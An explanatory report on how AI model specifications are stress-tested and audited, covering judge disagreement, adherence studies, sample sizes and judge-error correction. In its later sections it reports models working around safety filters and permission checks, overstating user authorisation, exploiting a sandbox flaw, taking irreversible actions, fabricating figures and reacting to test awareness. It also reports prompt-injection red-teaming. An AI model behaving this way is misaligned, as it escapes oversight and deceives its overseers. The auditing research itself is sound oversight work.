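The researchers then checked answers from five OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini) against the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as judges. Each received the whole Spec, the request and the answer, and rated the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if at least two judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the results for 1,000 scenarios from each group.

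| Scenarios | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's five | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most. Scenarios where all five models failed were 4.6 times as common when answers varied widely. If the text were clear, these scenarios should have been rarer, because a wider spread of answers makes it more likely that at least one passes, as well as that at least one fails. Across scenarios sorted by how much OpenAI's models disagreed, the share in which all five failed rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end.

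Zhang and colleagues then read some of the flagged cases and found several kinds of fault, including direct contradiction. Under the Spec, models had to "assume best intentions" but also avoid helping with harm, and its list of restricted content did not cover every risky subject. A model asked for information with both research uses and dangers could break the second principle by answering and the first by refusing.

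Other clauses were open to interpretation. When models were asked whether an internet company should charge poorer regions less, one answer focused on fairness and another on revenue. The judges found that both failed to "assume an objective point of view", but it isn't obvious what an objective answer would be.

The Spec could also be too coarse. When a user in a dangerous situation asked how to make a gun from household items, all five models refused, but only some suggested safer forms of self-defence. All five passed, although a frightened user would find some answers much more helpful than others.

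### Does disagreement mean that the text is at fault?

Models can disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with the text, so disagreement doesn't by itself show that the text is faulty. The twelve models came from four companies with different training data, methods and aims. A difference between Claude's and Grok's answers is very weak evidence of a fault in a document that OpenAI wrote.

OpenAI's five models make a better comparison, but they also differ in size, age and training. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, eleven months before the version of the Spec that the judges applied, although it updated the model later. OpenAI says its models depart from the Spec because training may lag behind the text, may accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and can never cover every situation. Any of these could make the models disagree even when a clause is clear.

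Even when all five models fail a scenario, that does not prove the Spec contradicts itself. Suppose the Spec clearly forbids falsely promising the user a guaranteed 50% saving, but all five models do so to some degree under pressure, one boldly and another in slightly softer terms. Their responses would differ and all would fail, but the fault would lie in the models. Difficult requests can therefore raise both disagreement and failure rates even when the Spec is clear.

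At least one of OpenAI's five models passed in about 95% of the scenarios where they disagreed strongly, so in those cases the Spec, as the judges read it, did allow an acceptable answer. The failure count also depends heavily on how many judges must object to fail an answer. The share of scenarios in the highest range where all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4% if one objection is enough.

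Disagreement among the judges is probably better evidence about the text, because they all read the same Spec and answer. On 5,000 answers they reached a kappa of 0.42, which Zhang and colleagues describe as moderate. Pairs of judges agreed about 72% of the time on average, but chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement, given how often each judge flagged answers.

Differences in strictness could explain some of this disagreement, but not all of it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers and o3 flagged 35.5%. If Claude were only stricter, it would have flagged everything o3 flagged. But the two judges disagreed on 32.5% of answers, which means that about 10% of all answers were flagged by o3 and passed by Claude. So they were often applying the words differently. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the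 answer because it contained no false statements, while Claude flagged the omission itself as a breach of factual accuracy. A drafter could add a sentence saying whether such omissions count as a breach.

In a blog post accompanying the paper, Zhang and colleagues concede that gaps in the Spec may not be the only cause of the differences. They also note that the values they used came from Claude's conversations and that Claude models did most of the scoring. The method therefore works best for choosing which of several hundred thousand cases a person should read. A stronger test would be to rewrite one clause, keep the answers and judges the same, and see whether the judges agree more often. If they do, the old wording was at least part of the problem.

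### How OpenAI and Anthropic collect criticism

OpenAI (2024) published the Model Spec in May 2024 as a first draft for discussion. It released later versions as finished updates, so outsiders who comment on one version can mostly influence only the next. Review before release is internal. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and representatives of several departments approve the result.

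The company asks its writers to identify and resolve conflicts between rules, which is the kind of repair the stress test calls for. For example, honesty can clash with warmth, so under the section on lying, the model should be polite but not tell white lies that could become flattery against the user's interest.

OpenAI has also consulted the public. It was already running pilot studies with around 1,000 people when it revised the Spec in February 2025. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an August 2025 study with about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people hold different values, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking, all without reading the Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec.

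The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The researchers tried two ways of turning these disagreements into amendments. In the first, a model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants' rankings. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed subtler points, such as that participants would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, but could not review nearly as much material.

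The 80% figure offers only limited reassurance because it compares people's judgments with one model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that a different model might have read it differently. The researchers also did not show participants the final amendments, so nobody knows whether the new wording matches what participants wanted. Participants judged each answer in isolation, without considering, for instance, what permissive rules on political persuasion might do across millions of conversations. OpenAI weighed such risks internally, then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical.

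OpenAI made the adopted changes quickly. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the revision of 12 September 2025 included several improvements based on this public input and also clarified when a model should keep confidential the instructions it receives from OpenAI or a developer. Many later changes had other causes. In October 2025 the company extended its self-harm guidance to cover signs of delusion and mania, and in December it added principles for users under 18. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false premises and removed advice meant for older models.

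The most recent version, which OpenAI introduced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganises the document around five values. Within a week, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous text and found a fault by reading alone. A new rule tells the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in what looks like a simulation, unless told otherwise. Mowshowitz asked why the rule mentions only side effects, when the direct effects may be just as real. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give no guidance on difficult cases. This is a serious criticism by OpenAI's own standard, since the company wants its examples to show hard conflicts. Easy examples can also make a draft look clearer than it is, because readers will agree on them even when the rule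 is vague.

In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot by voting on existing principles or adding their own (*Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). For the constitution of January 2026, it sought comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Asking Claude is a sensible way to find passages that a model might misread, but Anthropic trained those models on its own earlier principles, so they may well share the company's blind spots. When Anthropic announced the document, it did not say which passages it had changed in response to the comments.

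Anthropic invited outsiders to criticise the published text of Claude's constitution, and some have questioned its aims more than its wording. Shany (2026), in *In Claude We Trust?*, asks what could go wrong in surveillance or armed conflict when a constitution does not name human rights. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, want Anthropic to tie the constitution's undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Earlier AI constitutions drew some of their principles from that declaration, according to Zhang and colleagues.

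Human rights law would give reviewers more settled definitions, though rights conflict too, as privacy and free expression often do. A stress test could measure whether readers agree more often about the revised text. But even perfect agreement among readers would not settle whether a company should bind its model to human rights law, because that is a question about aims.

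## How does an auditor check a running system against its documentation?

Suppose the city adopts the redrafted housing rules and buys the software. A year later, an auditor checks whether the software does what the three clauses require. Auditing a chatbot against its model spec involves much the same steps, though most of them are harder.

### Which system and which document?

The auditor first writes down exactly which versions of the system and the text the audit covers. If the supplier updated the housing software in March, a test in April gives no evidence about February's flags. The rules may have changed too, and software that followed the old clauses in January did not breach new ones that took effect in June.

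One AI product name can cover several models. Anthropic offers the same model as Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted organisations, and as Claude Fable 5.1, for everyone else. Fable has stricter safeguards, which pass some risky requests to an older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, a report on the tests it ran before release, describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that a coding agent would read. With one layer of defence switched off, 9.26% of the attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded. But the older Claude Opus 4.8 had served 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

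The 9.26% figure is right for a customer, because the product includes the older model, but it is almost useless as evidence about Fable 5.1's own behaviour. Settings can mislead in the same way. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had let the model reason before answering, because a default had changed.

Outsiders are less likely to notice such things. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that companies may serve a compressed variant of a model, which is cheaper to run, without disclosing it.

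An auditor also has to choose which version of the document to test against. OpenAI revises its Model Spec often, so a model can fail a rule that did not exist when OpenAI trained it. Someone deciding whether to rely on the model today needs the current version, but judging whether OpenAI kept its word requires the version in force when it trained the model.

### Turning the text into testable claims

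Next the auditor breaks each clause into statements that can be true or false on their own. Clause 3 of the housing redraft contains two. Before any payment stops, a caseworker must have opened the claim and must have recorded a reason. Clause 2 contains at least three. The software must take claims in the order of the list, must not flag more than 5% of the month's claims, and must not stop flagging early. Splitting them matters because software that flags nothing stays within the 5% limit but still breaks the requirement not to stop early.

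Auditors can reasonably split a long document in different ways, and their choice affects the results. Three teams divided versions of OpenAI's Model Spec into 46 statements, 197 "tenets" and 225 "focus areas", respectively. The Spec's heading "Be honest and transparent" includes the narrower rules "Do not lie" and "Express uncertainty". A model that sincerely presents a guess as a fact fails the broad rule. If the auditor tests only the two narrower rules, the same answer passes "Do not lie" and fails "Express uncertainty", so the failure rate is 50% instead of 100%.

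Some passages contain no testable claim, such as those in Claude's constitution that rely on the model's judgement. An auditor who invents a precise test for one is partly writing a new rule, so listing the passage as untested is more honest.

### What each level of access can settle

The claims an auditor can settle depend on whether the auditor can read the system's logs or only send it queries. The table gives examples for both kinds of access from the housing software and from a model spec.

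| Access | Housing claim | Model spec claim |
|---|---|---|
| Queries: send inputs, read outputs | An invented claim with a 25% income change appears on the list | The model admits to being an AI when a user sincerely asks |
| Logs of real use | No month's flags exceeded 5% | Agents asked before deleting users' files |
| Internal records: design papers, change histories, training documents | The supplier never approved an automatic stop | The developer checked its training data for secret loyalties |
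| Internals: program code, or a model's weights and internal activity | No path through the code stops a payment without a caseworker's entry | A false answer was a mistake and not a lie |

Queries can prove a breach with a single clear example, but they can't prove that no breach exists, however many good answers they produce. An auditor limited to queries would discover the automatic stops after fourteen days only by leaving a test claim unanswered for that long, whereas the same fault is obvious in the logs.

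An auditor can read a system's code to check whether a claim holds in every possible case, at least for simple software. Nobody can yet read a large neural network that way, so examining a chatbot's internals gives weaker evidence. It can still help an auditor check claims about honesty, since whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model represents as true. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.1 and found signs of what it calls "knowing fabrication", as it had in earlier models.

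Vadlamani and colleagues match these levels to the people who usually have them. Outside researchers, civil society groups and users have *black-box* access, which lets them only query the system. Trusted third parties usually get *grey-box* access, with some documentation and controlled tests, and regulators may get the same or more. Developers' own teams have *white-box* access to everything, including training data. Even so, users come across failures in daily life that a team with full access may never think to test for.

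### Choosing cases and confirming breaches

If the logs are complete, the housing auditor can check clause 3 for every stopped payment, using a short program to compare the payments with the caseworkers' entries. A chatbot's answers have to be read and interpreted, so its auditor must choose which ones to examine. Conversations drawn at random from real use show how often breaches happen. Prompts written for each claim cover rules that rarely come up in ordinary use, such as those on weapons. A deliberate search for failures finds the worst behaviour, but the failure rate it produces depends on how hard the auditor looked.

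Most large studies then use another model as judge, often with a short rubric for each case. In an example from *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), a developer instructs a chatbot to answer only with a single haiku, whatever happens, and a user asks for three romantic haiku. A judge without guidance might reward an answer with three haiku as more helpful, but the developer's instruction takes priority under the Model Spec, so the rubric accepts exactly one haiku.

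Judges make mistakes, so a person should read the apparent breaches before anyone reports them. Most of the models Ahmed and colleagues tested scored badly on a rule in OpenAI's Spec about preventing imminent harm. When the researchers read the apparent breaches, they found that in one scenario the judges had failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. The rule told models to try to prevent harm but also to give a disclaimer and only generic advice, and the judges had applied the second part literally.

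An auditor who only counted those answers would report that the models neglect people in danger, even though the models had done what a sensible reader would want. It would be better for the auditor to report a fault in the rule and send the clause back to the people who wrote it.

For each confirmed breach, the auditor reports the versions, the clause, the evidence, how often it happened and how severe it was. A count of breached clauses would not show that some breaches are more serious than others. Suppose the housing software flagged 5.1% of claims in one month and stopped forty payments without a caseworker in another. Both are breaches, but the first takes a little of the caseworkers' time and the second may leave tenants unable to pay their rent.

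### Three audits of model specs

Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers. They held that, at a minimum, a company's model should follow the company's own rules when the company's own model is the judge. They call this agreement between the specification, the answers and the judge *three-way consistency*. For Claude, they used Anthropic's 2023 constitution as the specification and a Claude model both to answer and to judge.

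The audit covered 46 statements from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic and 23 from Sparrow, a research chatbot that Google's DeepMind described in 2022. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to turn each statement into scenarios and then into prompts, over several rounds. They kept 20 prompts per statement for the final audit, 2,360 in all, and checked a small random sample by hand. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64, where 1 would mean the judge accepted every answer.

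Google's low score is the hardest to interpret because, as Chan notes, it is unclear whether Sparrow's rules still apply to Google's models. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had no document of this kind in the study, so Ahmed and colleagues could only measure those companies' models against other companies' rules. A model that fails a rule its developer never adopted has not deviated from its developer's documentation. For example, Claude models did poorly on OpenAI's rule that refusals should usually take one sentence, but that is weak evidence of whether Claude works as Anthropic intended.

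Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda put models under more pressure in *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable tenets and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, and tested seven models against each document. They used Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, to simulate multi-turn conversations in which the other side tries to provoke a breach. They also used a second method to search single answers for failures that long conversations can miss. They then checked flagged transcripts against the text of the documents and compared their findings with each company's system card.

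Newer models did much better. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The most severe breach by a GPT model also dropped, from 10 to 7 on a ten-point scale. Three kinds of failure remained common:

- denying or obscuring that the model is an AI when a business has given it a persona
- taking irreversible actions when working as an agent
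- inventing figures with false precision

Jakkli and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from training on the specifications, from better training in general, or from models recognising that they were being tested.

OpenAI published its own suite in March 2026. Guo and Wolfe used 596 prompts to cover 225 clauses, all about text. Models such as GPT-5 helped write the prompts and rubrics, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. The team also wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked whether the rubric led to the same verdict as the human label. When it did not, they checked the rubric, the judge and the human label for errors.

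GPT-5 Thinking scored each real answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. The later GPT-5.3 Instant complied in 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe point out that the older models were trained before the current text existed, which explains part of the gap.

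| | Cases | What counts as a pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 2,360 generated prompts, chosen to draw out both good and bad answers | The developer's own model judges that the answer follows the statement | 64% to 82% adherence |
| Jakkli and colleagues | Simulated conversations designed to provoke breaches, plus a search for single bad answers | No breach that survives a check against the text | 15.0% to 2.0% violations (Claude), 11.7% to 3.6% (GPT) |
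| Guo and Wolfe | 596 short everyday prompts | At least 6 out of 7 from GPT-5 Thinking | 72% to 89% compliance |

### Why the rates cannot be compared

The last two studies both tested GPT-4o. It failed 28% of OpenAI's simple everyday prompts but had a violation rate of only 11.7% in conversations designed to provoke violations. Comparing the two rates directly would imply that GPT-4o behaves better under attack, which is very unlikely.

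The difference probably comes mostly from what each team counted. Guo and Wolfe wanted to measure ideal behaviour, including tone and the quality of the work, so they counted a decent answer that earned 5 out of 7 as a failure. On the section of the Spec about doing the best work, GPT-4o trailed GPT-5 Thinking by almost 30 percentage points. Mediocre work falls short of that standard, but few people would call it a violation. Jakkli and colleagues counted violations, and only after checking them. The two teams also divided the Spec differently.

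Ahmed and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that would produce a range of good and bad answers, so a score of 0.759 does not mean that about a quarter of ordinary answers break the rules. Guo and Wolfe give a similar warning about their own suite, which they did not weight by importance or by how people use the models. Comparisons within one study are more reliable because every model was tested the same way. The two studies that compared several generations of models at length both found that newer models follow their specifications better, and this finding is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

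None of the three teams drew its cases from real conversations. Jakkli and colleagues' tests were the closest to difficult real use, with long exchanges, personas and tasks with consequences, but they tried to provoke breaches, which most users don't do. Guo and Wolfe's prompts look more like everyday requests, but they are short and don't cover images or agent tasks. Ahmed and colleagues used single prompts and had the models always choose the most probable next word. This made the answers more repeatable, but chatbots don't usually run this way.

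### Results for newer models

Developers have released several models since these studies, and most of the available results come from the developers themselves. Anthropic found, using its own measures, that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, followed the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet 5 also said much more often that it might be in a test. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model's adherence to the constitution as "particularly high".

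Mythos 5.1, from September, did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. It was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 scored best of any model so far on the same audit, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

These results fit the trend that Jakkli and colleagues found, but they do not extend its numbers, because Anthropic's audit measures misaligned behaviour in general and not the share of constitutional tenets that a model breaks. When Anthropic did score Claude Mythos Preview's adherence to the constitution in April, it used a scale from −3 to +3, according to the summary *Constitutional Adherence*. A score of +1.36 for honesty does not convert into a violation rate. The newest models also make simulated tests harder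 to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2.

### What only live records reveal

An auditor with live records can measure how often a behaviour occurs in practice. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, the model either worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, or launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. In each case it was trying to finish the user's task. Monitoring of Opus 5 had found problems at a similar rate.

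At a rate of 0.01%, a system that produces a million responses would produce about a hundred such cases. But if the 596 prompts in OpenAI's suite had come from the same kind of work, the chance of seeing even one would have been about 6% at most. The 0.01% rate is also not comparable with the 2.0% that Jakkli and colleagues found for Sonnet 4.6, because they deliberately looked for problems, while Anthropic mostly monitored ordinary work.

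Live records also capture conditions that a test designer might not think to recreate, such as a broken permission check or a very long conversation. Testers normally build environments in which permission checks work, and few evaluations run as long as the conversations that Chan says can weaken a model's safeguards.

Some deviations disappear before an outsider can test for them. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok made frequent antisemitic comments after someone changed its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, without authorisation. Once a company reverses such a change, the system behaves normally again, but a dated history of the prompt would still show what changed and for how long.

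Records have limits too. People's conversations are private, and the records don't include dangerous requests that nobody has made yet. Vadlamani and colleagues add that auditors of a large system have to filter its records automatically to find the relevant ones, and the filter can make errors. Anthropic's figures come from its employees during a pilot before release, so they may not represent how the public uses the model. By the definitions used here, that monitoring falls between pre-deployment testing and a post-deployment audit.

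Neither method caught everything at Anthropic. An outside partner noticed Fable 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. The partner investigated and found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity but acknowledged that its internal evaluations had missed this and other recent incidents that outside evaluators caught. It said its automated audit has limited coverage of very long tasks and tasks with several agents.

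An auditor can combine the two approaches. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a test of destructive behaviour by resampling transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. Resampling means taking a recorded session and having a model produce the next step again. The situation is realistic and the auditor can repeat it, but nobody learns what would have happened afterwards.

### The case for adherence reports

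Outsiders can query a running system, but only the developer holds most of the live records. Chan therefore argues that developers should regularly publish evidence of how well their models follow their specs. Without that evidence, parents might trust a model that ignores its rules on children, or avoid one that follows them. A company could also respond to public criticism by rewriting its spec without changing the model.

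Chan's proposed report starts with the tests done before release. For every behaviour in the spec, the system card should give a test result or explain why there is none. This would expose gaps that are now easy to overlook. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, discusses actions that destroy data, but according to Chan it does not clearly test whether the model pauses for approval when it should.

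After release, the developer should publish adherence in actual use, with an explanation of how it measured this and in a way that protects users' privacy. It could do so in a periodic report, an updated system card or a live dashboard. For each significant violation, Chan wants the following:

- a description of the incident and its severity
- how the developer investigated
- what it did to resolve the problem
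- what it changed to prevent a repeat

The incidents should be collected in one place, perhaps with a link from each rule in the spec to the times a model broke it. A reader could then tell whether a failure was a single accident or part of a pattern.

Chan also asks developers to describe their processes, such as their target level of adherence, how often they test, who is responsible, and whether employees can report serious violations. If a company announces a process and later abandons it without a good reason, readers learn something about how seriously it takes the spec. A developer might use signed messages from its hardware to let outsiders verify that the system prompt in use matches the published one, though Chan notes that this could slow the system down.

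Existing publications cover parts of this check. Askell and colleagues promise in Claude's constitution that Anthropic will be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from Anthropic's intentions, for example in system cards, and the cards describe incidents and monitoring. But the monitoring rate for Mythos 5.1 combines several kinds of misconduct and is not tied to particular passages of the constitution. Guo and Wolfe break their results down by section of the Model Spec, but their prompts do not come from real use.

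Chan concedes several difficulties. Outsiders may be unable to verify the figures, and training details are often commercially sensitive. A published list of monitoring metrics could help attackers avoid detection. The figures may also not mean much, since nobody knows whether the difference between 95% and 98% adherence matters, and two companies may test behaviours with the same name differently. The two results for GPT-4o show how serious this last problem is. A developer could reduce it by publishing its test cases, its pass mark and a sample of the failures along with the percentage, so that readers can see whether the violations were serious, such as an irreversible deletion, or minor, such as a slightly dull poem.

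## How much evidence does an audit need, and how can its result mislead?

Published test cases and sample failures help readers understand a violation rate, but readers also need to know how many cases the auditor checked. Suppose the housing auditor reads the files on twenty stopped payments and finds a caseworker's decision in each. If one stop in twenty lacked a decision over the whole year, a sample of that size would still include none of those stops 36% of the time.

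### How many cases are enough?

A short program can check every stopped payment if the log is complete. But suppose the caseworkers write their decisions in free text, so a person has to read each file. The auditor wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of stopped payments lacked a decision.

To find the sample size, assume that the claim is false and exactly 1% of stops lacked one. A stop drawn at random then has a 0.99 chance of being in order, and n of them are all in order with a chance of 0.99 to the power n. The auditor needs this chance to be 5% or less:

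0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.07

So the auditor needs 299 randomly drawn stops without a single breach. The 95% means that when the true rate is 1% or more, this method will wrongly support the claim at most one time in twenty, since a higher rate makes a clean sample even less likely. It does not mean that this city's true rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. That chance would also depend on what the auditor knew beforehand.

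A single breach among the 299 files defeats the claim. An auditor who expects an occasional breach can plan to read 473 files and tolerate one, but has to decide this in advance. An auditor who finds a breach and then keeps drawing files until the numbers look better is running a much weaker test.

As a rule of thumb, if an audit finds no failures in n cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this rule to eight public collections of prompts used to provoke harmful answers. Seven have the 299 prompts needed for a limit of 1%. None has the roughly 3,000 needed for a limit of 0.1%, as the largest has 2,100. A model that answered one such prompt in a thousand harmfully would have a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. An auditor would need about 30,000 cases for a limit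 of 0.01%, which is roughly the rate Anthropic found when it monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1.

All these figures are valid only if the cases are independent. If one tired caseworker handled a hundred of the 299 stops in a single afternoon, the auditor learns much less from those hundred than from a hundred stops on different days. Three hundred rewordings of one prompt have the same problem.

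It takes more cases to learn whether a system has got worse. Suppose the violation rate was 2% last year and the auditor wants to notice if it has risen to 4%. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives a formula for the number of cases needed in each period:

n = [1.960 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and p̄ is their average. The 1.960 limits false alarms to 5% when the rate hasn't changed, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂. For rates of 2% and 4%, the formula gives about 1,140 cases in each period. An auditor who checked only 299 in each would miss the doubling about 70% of the time. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,800 cases in each period.

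### When the judge makes mistakes

These calculations also assume that the auditor identifies breaches without error. When a model does the judging and breaches are rare, its mistakes can badly distort the result.

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 answers, of which 200 (2%) are breaches. It catches 90% of the breaches, which is 180, and wrongly flags 3% of the 9,800 sound answers, which is 294. The judge therefore reports 474 breaches, a rate of about 4.7%, and most of the answers it flags are sound.

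Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, undo this distortion with a formula that dates from 1978. In terms of breaches, it is:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the example, that is (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.0174 / 0.87 = 0.02, the true 2%.

In practice the auditor has to estimate the judge's two error rates by having people label some of the same answers, and the corrected violation rate depends heavily on those estimates. It would be 3.1% if the estimated false-flag rate were 2%, but 0.9% if the estimate were 4%. Errors of that size are common with 200 sound answers in the labelled set. Lee and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the labelled set and the main sample.

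With so few breaches, it may be easier for people to read all 474 flagged answers. That removes the false alarms and leaves 180 breaches, or 1.8%. The other 20 are among the 9,526 answers that the judge passed, so the auditor should read a random sample of those too.

Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the mix of cases changes, provided the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is actually right or wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this condition can fail when an auditor compares two models. On biology questions from a knowledge test, the gap between a judge's catch rate and its false-flag rate was 0.53 for one model's answers and only 0.18 for the other's, compared with 0.87 in the example above. A small gap magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. Correcting both models' scores with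 the judge's error rates on one model's answers led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

An auditor who compares this year's model with last year's should have people label answers from both, because the newer model may make fewer mistakes or may make ones that are harder for the judge to spot.

### Random cases and hard cases

Suppose the housing auditor suspects that staff cut corners in the week before Christmas, draws 100 stops from that week, and finds 12 without a decision. Checking a suspect week is a sensible way to find a fault, but the 12% rate is weak evidence about the rest of the year. If that week accounts for 2% of the year's stops, and a random sample from the other weeks shows a rate of 0.5%, the estimated rate for the year is 0.02 × 12% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or about 0.7%.

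*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends this kind of re-weighting when existing test cases don't match the conditions in which people use a system. It works here because the auditor knows how many stops fall in Christmas week. But an auditor can't assign a weight to a prompt that a professional tester spent days perfecting, because nobody knows how often ordinary users will send it.

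In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared random cases with hard ones. They took random ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the replies to predict how often the model would misbehave, then checked the predictions after release. The hard cases were OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave.

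The random conversations correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The challenging prompts did so in 7 of 13, about what guessing would achieve.

Predicting the rate itself was harder. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five, but the worst was too low by a factor of 21. That prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Assuming that each rate would match the previous model's worked about as well overall, mostly because many rates barely changed. The researchers traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the test environment and the real product, which better engineering could reduce.

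Outside auditors rarely have access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, the predicted rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones. But for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agent work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Outsiders can therefore use public chat data to get a rough estimate for ordinary chat, but not for agents.

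Random sampling is a poor way to find the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. An auditor who wants to know whether a model can help with a weapon has to try to make it do so. One success proves that the failure is possible, and the auditor should report only that, not a rate.

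### What changes after the audit

Suppose the housing audit ends in March. In April the supplier retrains the software, in May a manager tells caseworkers to clear their queue every Friday, and in June a factory closes and thousands of new people apply. Any of these changes could make the March figures out of date, even though only the first altered the software.

Chatbots change in similar ways. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists shifts in users and prompts, new model versions, and changes to tools, document collections and refusal policies. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

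An AI product can change while its name stays the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months. DeepSeek documented those releases, but Abraham and Bucknall found that most providers record new launches much more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models.

Repeating a full audit every week would be expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to detect changes in a system's behaviour. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, treat detection as a series of bets. The auditor sends the same prompts to the audited version and the current one, and a scoring program rates every answer for a behaviour such as toxicity. Each bet is that a small neural network can tell the two sets of scores apart.

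The network starts with an imaginary stake of 1, which grows when its bets succeed. If the behaviour hasn't changed, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check the results after every batch and raise the alarm when the stake reaches 20, while keeping the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. A tolerance setting lets the auditor ignore changes too small to matter.

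Richter and colleagues tried the test on three small open models after removing their safety training to varying degrees. It detected almost 80% of even the subtlest changes within 2,000 answers, and raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. Detecting larger changes took only hundreds of prompts. But the test detects only changes that its scoring program measures, and the researchers warn that it can miss a highly isolated change, such as a backdoor that a rare phrase activates. It also requires access to the audited version, or at least a stock of its old answers.

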